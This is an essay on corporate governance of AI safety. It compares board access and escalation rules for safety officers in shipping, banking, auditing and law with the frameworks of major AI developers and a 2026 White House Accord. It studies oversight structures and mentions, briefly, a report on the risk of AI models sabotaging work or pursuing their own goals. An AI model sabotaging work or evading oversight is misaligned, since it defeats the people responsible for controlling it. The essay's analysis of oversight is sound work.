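Britain acted first, in shipping. *The Merchant Shipping (Operations Book) Regulations 1988* (UK Statutory Instruments, 1988) made the owner of every British passenger ship on short sea routes name a designated person to monitor its safe operation. If the owner was a company, this person had direct access to its board of directors. Most breaches of the regulations carried a fine of up to £2,000, but an owner who failed to give the designated person enough authority and resources could be taken to a higher court, where the regulations set no maximum. None of the financial rules above treats this failure as an offence in quite the same way.

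The international code is looser. According to AFCAN, a French association of ships' captains, it asks each company to designate a person ashore with direct access to "the highest level of management", which a company could read as the chief executive. But the code also defines the job as a link between the company and the people on its ships, so the crew needs a way to get information to the designated person. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Designated persons* therefore says that crew at all levels should be able to contact this person, who should be able to act on legitimate concerns. Staff would need the same direct access to an AI safety officer, because a tester who has to go through the research lead may never reach the officer.

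The link also makes it harder for senior people to claim ignorance afterwards. ITIC's *Designated Person*, an insurer's account of the role, describes the aim as preventing senior managers from escaping responsibility by saying they knew nothing of what happened aboard. Similarly, directors who have received a written warning can't easily say they didn't know about the problem. They can reject the warning, but they will later have to explain why. This may be the most useful effect of board access when an officer has no power to stop anything.

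British shipping regulations allowed the captain to depart from the company's instructions when safety required it, whereas the safety officer in the pathogen case had no power to hold back the release.

### What the bank studies found

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, examines how 372 American banks performed in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, with details of the risk officer's position for a smaller group of them. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on share returns and return on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, mostly by losing less. Familiar measures of good governance, such as the proportion of independent directors, had little connection with performance or were associated with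 worse results.

Banks chose their own reporting lines, and a cautious board is likely both to want to hear from the risk officer and to avoid the worst mortgage investments. The direct line could therefore be a sign of caution and have no effect of its own. A study of returns also measures outcomes for shareholders, so it would not detect dangers to other people that did not affect the share price.

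In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied more than seventy large American bank holding companies over a longer period, using a broader index of the strength and independence of risk management. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk, which is the size of losses on a share's worst days. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

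Measuring the index before the outcome makes it less likely that the losses caused the change in risk management. But a bank may well hire a powerful risk officer in the same year that it decides to become more careful, and that decision would then explain both the score and the lower risk. The index also combines too many factors to show which of them mattered, so the results don't rule out that paying a risk officer well is as important as letting her see the directors.

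Later work is less encouraging. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of the new, complex derivatives. They suggest that risk officers saw their job as raising returns for a given level of risk, and that trading managers relaxed once somebody else was watching. This study has the same weakness as the favourable ones, because the banks chose whether to appoint the officer. The second explanation is still a concern for AI developers, since a research lead might worry less about a borderline test result if catching dangers had become the safety officer's job.

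Congress then required a board risk committee at banks with at least $10 billion in assets and a chief risk officer at those with $50 billion, under the Dodd-Frank Act, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. René Stulz, James Tompkins, Rohan Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, because its purpose is to help the bank take the risks it wants, which may be no smaller than before. That may satisfy shareholders, but a government worried about catastrophic harm would have to set the acceptable level of risk in law, because better information will not make a board want less risk.

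Bank Director gives the example of JPMorgan, which had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when a trading strategy at its London investment office lost $6 billion in 2012. One loss doesn't show that the arrangement generally fails, and JPMorgan survived comfortably. But its chief executive told a Senate committee that the London office, which had its own risk officer, had misinformed senior management. If so, senior managers with good access to the board could only have passed on the wrong information.

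The evidence modestly supports having a strong, well-paid risk officer, though at least one serious study suggests otherwise. None of these studies isolates the effect of private sessions or removal clauses, and the argument for them rests largely on cases in which an officer lacked them.

### Three officers who gave warnings

Ronald Cathcart was chief risk officer of Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender that became the largest bank failure in American history in September 2008. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2010 that executives increasingly shut him out of their meetings as the bank's condition worsened. Early in 2008 he told a director that he could no longer do his job. Within weeks Kerry Killinger, the bank's chairman and chief executive, dismissed him.

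Cathcart could reach a director, but he could not count on attending the important meetings, and nothing protected him from being removed by the man he was complaining about. The 2014 American bank rule would have improved his reporting line but would not have required the board to approve his dismissal. The bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had little need for Cathcart to tell it about the bank's lending. Senate investigators found that its examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years, and that the agency had taken little forceful action. The agency also got more than a tenth of its income from Washington Mutual's fees.

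Until 2004, Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board the bank was growing too fast and had a dangerous sales culture. By his account, the minutes left out his remark, and the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, dismissed him and gave the job to a sales manager with no experience in risk. Crosby said he had removed Moore in a reorganisation, and a review by KPMG, the bank's auditor, rejected Moore's allegations.

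Moore had the hearing that Cathcart struggled to get, but he had no protection from dismissal by the chief executive, and the investigator of his case also depended on the bank for work. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority, heard about the case and had its own concerns about controls at HBOS, but it accepted the outcome of the KPMG review. Crosby sat on the regulator's board at the time. Moore's warnings were only partly about what brought the bank down. He was mainly concerned with selling to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from lending to companies. An officer can be right that an organisation is reckless but wrong about where the damage will appear, which makes it easier for a board to dismiss the warning as disproved.

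Michael Roseman, the chief risk officer of the broker MF Global, got further than either of them. In 2010 the firm began to buy large amounts of European government debt under Jon Corzine, its chairman and chief executive. EU banking rules allow one person to hold both posts only if the bank justifies it and the authorities agree. Roseman told Congress in 2012 that he had raised concerns with Corzine and the directors, particularly about whether the firm would have enough cash if markets worsened. The board heard him and raised the limits on the position. The company replaced him early in 2011, and his successor reported to the chief operating officer. The position had grown to about $6.3 billion by the time MF Global filed for bankruptcy that October.

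A rule against demoting the post would have kept Roseman's successor closer to the directors, but it probably would not have changed the decision, because the directors had listened to Roseman and disagreed with him. The congressional record contains no sign that he went to a regulator, and he had no duty to. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers, began to question MF Global's position after reading the firm's accounts in the spring of 2011, and in August it made the firm hold more capital against the position. If Roseman had been required to tell the regulator when the board rejected his warning, it could have asked the same questions several months earlier, while the position was smaller.

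## Who can reach the board at AI developers today

AI developers write their own rules on who can reach the board, and most of the published rules send safety findings only as far as executives. Anthropic has the post most like a safety officer, and its holder has been required to tell the directors about serious breaches of the company's framework. OpenAI has the more powerful board committee, which can halt a release but depends largely on executives for its information. Since September 2026, five of the six developers described here, all except Microsoft, have also promised that an independent committee of directors will receive safety reports.

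When staff have no reliable route to the board, directors can end up learning of a problem by chance, as happened at OpenAI. In late 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman, who both sat on the board, had mentioned the test during the meeting.

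### Six published routes

The table describes the companies' safety frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

| Developer | Who assesses a safety finding | Who approves a release | Route to the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and the same officer | Officer must report breaches that pose a material risk |
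| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership | Chief executive or a delegate | Board committee can ask for reports; board can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Internal councils approve the response to a dangerous capability | None described |
| Meta | A group of experts and managers | A leadership team | None described |
| xAI | Designated "risk owners" | Not stated | None described |
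| Microsoft | Teams that test the model | Executive officers or their delegates | General board oversight and internal audit |

None of these frameworks gives a named person the right to meet the directors without executives present, and none requires the board's consent before the company removes that person. Boards can still invite anyone they like, and some may regularly hear from safety staff in private. But this access is discretionary, and it is most likely to lapse when safety staff and the chief executive are on bad terms.

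### Anthropic's officer also approves releases

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and letting staff notify the officer anonymously of possible breaches. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. Reports about the officer's own conduct were to go to one or more directors through a separate procedure.

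This is an escalation duty, although the company imposed it on itself and can change it. It covers only breaches of the policy, so some dangers could fall outside it. The officer also decided how to interpret the policy. In the hypothetical pathogen case, an officer who agreed with the research lead that the test was unrealistic could conclude that the model had not reached the relevant capability. There would then be no breach to report, and the directors might never hear of the disagreement.

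The officer's other main power was to approve training and release decisions together with the chief executive. An officer who can refuse approval can stop a release alone, which the safety officer in the pathogen case could not do. But after approving a model, the officer has a reason to defend the decision. If a tester later finds that the safeguards were inadequate, the officer must report their own and the chief executive's mistake to the directors.

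In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder who understands the models is hard to mislead and hard for other executives to ignore. He also has a large stake in the company and a senior role in the research that produces its models. In the three lines model he would belong to both the first and second lines. The policy did not specify who could appoint or remove the officer, so his independence came mainly from his personal standing, which a successor hired from outside would not have.

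Some of the officer's decisions are close. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. For that reason, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was a cautious response, but it also shows why a board might want to hear from someone who had not helped make the original decision.

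Anthropic has also disclosed its own lapses. After the policy's first year, it reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and publishing them is more than most firms would do. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that a tight deadline produced rushed, worse tests. That may well be right, but because the company both identifies breaches and rewrites the rules, its directors also need to hear the case against such changes.

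Anthropic made two changes in 2026 that widened the routes. In February it revised its internal policy on reporting breaches, adding channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A tester who is worried but unsure can now ask without accusing anyone. In April the company gave new rights to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The Trust must now receive regular briefings. It can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer.

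Telling the Trust about a danger is useful because its trustees can replace directors who ignore it. But Anthropic says it provides the briefings, so trustees may hear mainly what management has prepared. An outside review would protect better against that, provided the trustees know enough to ask for one.

### OpenAI's committee can stop a release

OpenAI separates advice from approval more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or a person he designates, then decides whether to accept the recommendation and release the model. A member who objects to a release therefore does not have to overturn her own decision, but she may have to oppose the leadership that appointed her.

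The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay releases.

The committee gained stronger legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI finished restructuring into a company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, the committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, can require safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI would probably find these terms much harder to drop than a promise in its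 own framework.

On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power than any of the bank risk committees discussed earlier, but whether it uses that power depends on what it learns. An early version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for the Safety Advisory Group to send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, much as a Canadian actuary must send the directors a copy of a warning. The 2025 version gives the committee visibility into the process and lets it request reports from the leadership, but the committee must already suspect a problem to request one.

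Kolter's position helps somewhat, because when the restructuring took effect he did not sit on the operating company's board but could attend its meetings as an observer and see the safety information its directors received. Most of the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards. That overlap saves time and spreads knowledge, but it also means most of the people who might overrule the company were already helping to govern it.

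In July 2026 OpenAI put research and safety under one executive. The company could argue that this lets safety staff hear about research plans earlier and gives them a senior manager who can act on both research and safety. The SEC accepted similar reasoning when it let a fund's compliance officer work for the fund's adviser. But the executive can also settle a disagreement between a research lead and a safety tester before anyone outside the group hears of it. A safety officer who reported to that executive would have an even greater need for board access, because her manager would be responsible for the release date.

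### Boards that the chief executive controls

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's February 2025 framework names several internal councils that review and approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. The councils include people from outside the team that built the model, but their members are still employees. Alphabet's directors also oversee advertising, cloud computing and other businesses, and the framework does not describe how a dissenting council member would reach them.

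Meta's framework, also from February 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team that can demand more tests, require safeguards or approve the model. Microsoft's executive officers have a similar role, but its framework also falls under the company's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit and board oversight, and employees can raise concerns anonymously. Large public companies have audit committees, complaint channels and lawyers that a younger developer may lack, so their employees may be able to do more than a short AI framework describes.

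xAI's framework of August 2025 assigns particular risks to "risk owners". It also notes that employees have whistleblower protections if they tell government agencies about an imminent threat to public safety. This permits an external report without creating a duty to make one, and an imminent threat is a high bar for a result from a test.

Board access also matters less at Meta and xAI because the chief executive controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds a majority of the votes that elect its directors. Elon Musk has comparable control over xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Directors can question a release and put their objections on record, but the chief executive can eventually replace them. An officer at either company would gain more from a duty to report to an authority than from another private meeting with the board.

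### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' management of AI risk. It scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

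Governance, one of the four areas they examined, covered decision-making, advisory and challenge functions, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. One criterion was whether a company had a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit.

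The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, but a company that matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was the largest of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. A developer could give a risk officer access to its directors without waiting for a scientific advance.

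The scores measure what companies have written down. A firm with an excellent risk officer but a short framework would score badly, and one that ignored its detailed promises could score well. The scores also depend more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is, and assigning them involved judgement. Anthropic's 75% therefore indicates that it documents an officer's role unusually well, but not whether an officer who approves releases is independent enough to report on them.

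Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry, and that vague wording can be practical when nobody knows what the next model will do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine may give a company's lawyers another reason to avoid promising precisely who will tell the board what, and when. A law that itself specified the officer's rights would remove that incentive, because a company could not escape the duty by leaving it out of its framework.

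### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI broadly, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

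Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure that the company deals with the problems found.

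The wording of the fourth layer matters most for board access. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors. If a company took this literally, its directors would hear not only from the chief executive but also from the people who had seen the test results, and from an external auditor who could contradict both. None of the 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI described anything like this.

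However, the commitment does not specify who at each company must write to the committee, and it sets no deadline. An executive could edit a team's report before the directors see it, or attend every meeting where they discuss it. The four layers do not protect the pay or job of the person who delivers bad news, and they let companies decide which directors count as independent. At Meta, the committee's directors would owe their seats to the votes of the chief executive whose decisions they review.

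Under the Accord, no public authority receives a report, even when the board's committee has heard a serious warning and done nothing. In the pathogen case, the officer would lose her argument before the directors and the release would go ahead. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government also doesn't choose the auditors or prescribe how they should test models. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable and contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. A regulator might still argue that a company had misled the public by breaking a published promise, but someone outside the company would have to discover the breach.

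The signatories have a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary agreement. They said they would carry out the controls whether or not the law required them. Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of review. A voluntary agreement also spares Congress from writing procedures into law that the companies may soon find inadequate. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

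Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the Accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023, when AI models were much less powerful. It also warns that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company could cite the antitrust risk as a reason to keep its board arrangements private, even though a common standard would give each safety officer more support against her employer.

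On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the signatories, and the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made a weaker commitment about the board, that each company "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by the same January date to review its compliance with the Accord.

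OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, so it could probably meet the January target with little change. For the other developers, a meeting would show only that the committee existed, since a single presentation by the chief executive could meet the target. Better evidence would be whether the directors had met a safety tester alone, and what they had done the last time a team and an executive disagreed.

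### Internal audit as a second source for the board

A board can also send its own people to find out what is happening, and in most large companies internal auditors do this. Well before the Accord included internal auditors in its fourth layer, Schuett argued that frontier developers should have them. He means the third line in the three lines model of risk management, not a company's own tests of its AI models.

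Schuett expects auditors to help in three ways. They could find risk practices that don't work, such as a safety test that a product team can bypass. They could give the directors a more accurate picture of the remaining risk. They could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, so that a tester who distrusted her managers could raise concerns inside the company.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls, improved fraud prevention and a decline in perceived risk. As with the bank studies, well-run firms may simply be more likely to have good auditors. The findings also provide little evidence about catastrophic risks to outsiders.

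He acknowledges that audits slow people down and that senior management can capture the auditors, for example by influencing their careers or steering them away from awkward subjects. Audits also depend on the auditors' expertise. An experienced bank auditor may spot a missing signature at once but not know whether a biology test was realistic.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into practical choices and distinguishes three levels of audit. An audit of the model checks whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as monitoring and protection against theft. An audit of governance covers release decisions, escalation routes and the power to override a control.

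Audits of the model give the most direct information about danger, but they cost the most and can delay a release. Their results also go out of date quickly, because people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper, stay valid for longer and, unlike model audits, could test board access. An auditor might choose twenty worrying results from the past year and trace each one upward, comparing the tester's original note with what the directors read. If the warnings became milder at every step, the board would have evidence of a problem that no single report would reveal.

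Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. They consider more frequent reviews, rapid checks after particular events and continuous auditing. All three would catch problems sooner but take more time from the engineers and safety staff whose work is being audited.

The company must also decide who does the auditing. An outside firm is more independent but would have to see some of the developer's most sensitive secrets. Those secrets are easier to protect if employees do the audit, but employees may worry about offending people they may later work for. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see. Auditors could inspect the most sensitive material in a secure room or for a limited period.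 These precautions are sensible as long as management does not decide which evidence is too sensitive for the auditors.

An internal audit team would make a safety officer's warnings harder to suppress and could check her work. If she approved releases, as Anthropic's officer has done, the auditors could tell the directors whether she had become too lenient. But they would normally review the pathogen result only after she had begun to deal with it. Their reports would also go to the same board, so if the directors had already decided to release the model, an auditor who agreed with the safety officer would have nobody else to tell.

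## Warning management first: the order of steps and the deadlines

A duty to warn management first gives managers time to fix a problem, or to hide it, before any authority hears of it. Financial regulators differ on how long this time should be. US auditors follow a timetable that ends in one-business-day deadlines, while US securities lawyers never have to report outside the company. Most employees in the EU and the United States may go straight to an authority.

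### What management can do with an early warning

Management controls the model, so it can usually act fastest. In the pathogen case, the chief executive could postpone the release in an afternoon. An authority would first have to understand the test and then find a legal power to intervene. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* gives preliminary results from an anonymous survey in which very few insiders at AI companies trusted the government to handle a report quickly and knowledgeably.

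Talking to management also catches mistakes. The research lead may know that the tester used a version of the model without its output filter, or that the instructions the model produced contain an error that makes them useless. Two days of discussion would then spare the authority an investigation and the company a delayed release. Colleagues also have less reason to keep early results from the officer if they expect her to come to them first.

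There is some evidence that companies act on staff reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records from a large provider of internal reporting hotlines. Companies with heavier hotline use later faced fewer material lawsuits and lower government fines. This suggests that managers heard of problems in time to correct them, since heavy use would predict worse outcomes if it were mainly a sign of a troubled company. But companies that encourage reports are probably better run in other ways too. An ordinary hotline complaint is also easier to act on than a warning about a release that the chief executive has already approved.

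The case against warning management first is that it also gives a manager who wants to conceal a danger time to narrow the test until the worrying result disappears, move the tester to another project, or deal with each complaint separately. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes Boeing employees who had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss their complaints one at a time. An authority that had received all the reports could have seen the pattern. It could also notice when two AI developers found the same flaw in the same month.

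Retaliation can begin before anyone outside the company knows that an employee has raised a concern, as it did at Washington Mutual. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which would be harder to prove. Legal remedies are also slow. The federal investigation of a retaliation complaint by Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years.

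American law has at times given less protection to people who warned their managers first than to people who went outside the company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president, said his company had dismissed him after he complained to senior management, but he could not use the provision because he had not yet contacted the SEC. A law that required a safety officer to warn management first would have to protect her from the moment she did so.

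### The auditor's timetable

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out what an outside auditor must do on finding signs that a client has broken the law, for example by recording sales that never took place:

1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management "as soon as practicable" and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
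2. The auditor may then conclude that the act is material, that management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to depart from its standard report or resign. If so, it must report those conclusions to the board, again as soon as practicable.
3. The company has one business day after the board receives this report to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
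4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor who resigns must still send it.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company should therefore notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday, or the auditor should do so by the end of Wednesday. The company can still present the matter in its own words. The auditor only has to check whether it has received a copy of the company's notice, so nobody has to judge at this stage whether management's latest promise is good enough.

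However, these firm deadlines begin only after the auditor has made the hardest decision, which is whether management has acted in time. The statute sets no number of days for management to correct the problem, so an auditor who wants to keep a client can go on judging its progress "timely". Canada's rule for actuaries, who must also write to management first, has the same gap. A rule for AI developers could give management a fixed number of days to correct the problem, starting from the officer's first written warning.

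The law protects auditors from private lawsuits over the findings in reports they send to the SEC under these provisions. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send a report, and anyone else who caused the failure. A similar rule for AI developers could let a regulator fine an executive who talked the safety officer out of reporting. Auditors also can't earn a whistleblower award by skipping the steps. Under the SEC's award scheme, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*, a person who learned of wrongdoing through a required audit gets no award if the submission would be contrary to Section 10A.

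### Why so few reports reach the SEC

Auditors rarely reach the last steps. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 29 reports under Section 10A from 1996 to 15 May 2003. According to the GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), the SEC said it had investigated all of them. It had brought actions against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had corrected the problem after talking to the SEC.

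The accountants' professional body offered the explanation that managers and directors usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. If so, the threat of a report is usually enough to make them act. But at least some auditors stayed silent when they should have reported. The SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, and five of the six that had settled ended with auditors agreeing to suspensions of between one and ten years.

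The SEC was handling about 600 enforcement cases a year at the time, roughly 140 of them involving accounting or auditing. That is far more than 29 reports in seven years, but the difference does not measure how many auditors kept quiet, because in many of those cases the auditor may have missed the problem or the company may have corrected it.

Later figures are sparse. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), a routine paperwork notice, gives the number as fewer than ten reports a year. That was too few for the requirement to count as a "collection of information" under federal paperwork rules, and the SEC let its approval lapse in 2021. A blogger, Francine (2012), had asked the SEC for the yearly totals since 2007 and for copies of the reports. The agency withheld them as investigative records and said it had found no record of any action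 against an auditor for failing to report between January 2007 and September 2011, a period that included the financial crisis.

As with Canada's actuaries, outsiders can't tell whether the procedure works out of public view or hardly works at all. An AI authority could avoid this by publishing yearly totals without naming companies. The most useful total would be the number of formal warnings to management, which Section 10A does not produce. Two hundred warnings and five external reports would suggest that companies were fixing problems, while five of each would suggest that officers warned management only when they no longer expected it to act.

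### Lawyers stop at the board

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress told the SEC to write a similar rule for lawyers. The rule, Part 205 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), applies to lawyers who represent companies before the SEC. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it and tell the lawyer the result. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must take the matter to the directors, normally through the audit committee. If the company has no audit committee, she goes to a different committee made up of independent directors or, failing that, to the board as a whole.

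Her duty to report ends with the directors. If she thinks they have also failed to respond properly, she must explain why to them, but she does not have to tell the SEC. She may reveal confidential information to the SEC in some circumstances, for example to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury.

The rule also gives the company an easy way to end her duty. With the board's consent, it can hire a second lawyer to review the evidence. If that lawyer advises that the company has a "colorable defense" (one that is at least arguable), this can count as an appropriate response. In the pathogen case, if an outside evaluator called the test debatable, the officer would have nothing more to report, even though a debatable test is no reason to think the model is safe. A second opinion should end her duty only if it changes her mind.

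A company can also set up a special compliance committee of directors. A lawyer who reports to it has done her duty and need not assess what the committee does next. The committee may notify the SEC if the company ignores its recommendations. This arrangement relieves a junior lawyer of a frightening decision but gives it to directors who may have approved the conduct she is reporting.

The SEC originally proposed going further, in a November 2002 rule that became known as noisy withdrawal. The proposal would have required an outside lawyer whose warning got no proper response to stop representing the company if the violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to cause substantial financial injury. She would have had one business day to tell the SEC that she had withdrawn for "professional considerations". She would also have had to disown any filing she had worked on that she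 believed might be misleading. A lawyer employed by the company would have had to disown such filings too, but could have kept her job.

According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), supporters argued that internal reporting needed a further step for companies that refused to act, but more commenters objected. Some doubted that the SEC had the authority, and others saw conflicts with state ethics rules and foreign law. The American Bar Association warned of "driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". Several commenters expected clients to exclude lawyers from any meeting where they might hear something reportable.

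Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Under Attorney Conduct Provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley* (2003) reported that in January 2003 the SEC adopted the internal steps but not noisy withdrawal. The SEC asked for comments on an alternative in which the company would publicly disclose a lawyer's withdrawal within two business days, but did not adopt that either. The American Bar Association then revised its own model rules, partly to prevent further regulation, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal.

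The worry about meetings applies to a safety officer too, though less strongly if she has a legal right to see test data. Her work is also meant to protect outsiders, which weakens the case for keeping the company's secrets.

The SEC had never brought a case for breach of Part 205 nearly nineteen years after the rule took effect, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (2022). Lawyers may be complying, but the SEC also has little chance of finding out that a lawyer said nothing when every step happens inside the company and confidentiality covers most of it.

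### Rules that let employees skip management

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 encourages employees to report inside the company first but lets them go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that the directive also requires the company to acknowledge a report within seven days and to tell the employee what it has done within three months of acknowledging it. Employees do not have to wait for these deadlines to pass before going to an authority.

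Three months would be too long for a safety officer to wait before reporting outside, because Gomez and colleagues estimate that this is most of the time between major model releases. The seven-day acknowledgement is more useful because it gives the officer written proof that management knew.

When the SEC wrote the rules for its award programme in 2011, many companies wanted it to require employees to report internally first. The SEC declined and instead gave employees an incentive to do so. An employee who tells the company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days is treated as having reported to the SEC on the earlier date. Someone who warned her employer on 1 March and the SEC in late June would therefore count as having reported before a colleague who went to the SEC in May. She can also get credit for wrongdoing that the company uncovers while investigating her report.

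The rules treat compliance officers and internal auditors differently. They generally qualify for an award only if they wait until 120 days after reporting internally. They need not wait if they reasonably believe that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The wait affects only the award, so they can report to the SEC at any time. Still, the SEC evidently thought that people whose job is to find problems should normally give the company a chance to fix them.

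According to the SEC's annual reports from the late 2010s, roughly four in five current or former employees who won SEC whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns inside the company. This is encouraging for internal channels, because nobody had forced these people to use them. But the SEC went on to take enforcement action in all of these cases, so an internal report had not been enough. The figures can't show how often warning management first succeeds, because they leave out problems that a company solved after an internal report and people who gave up after their managers ignored or punished them. In its report for 2022, the SEC also stopped giving the numbers of insiders and outsiders among the winners.

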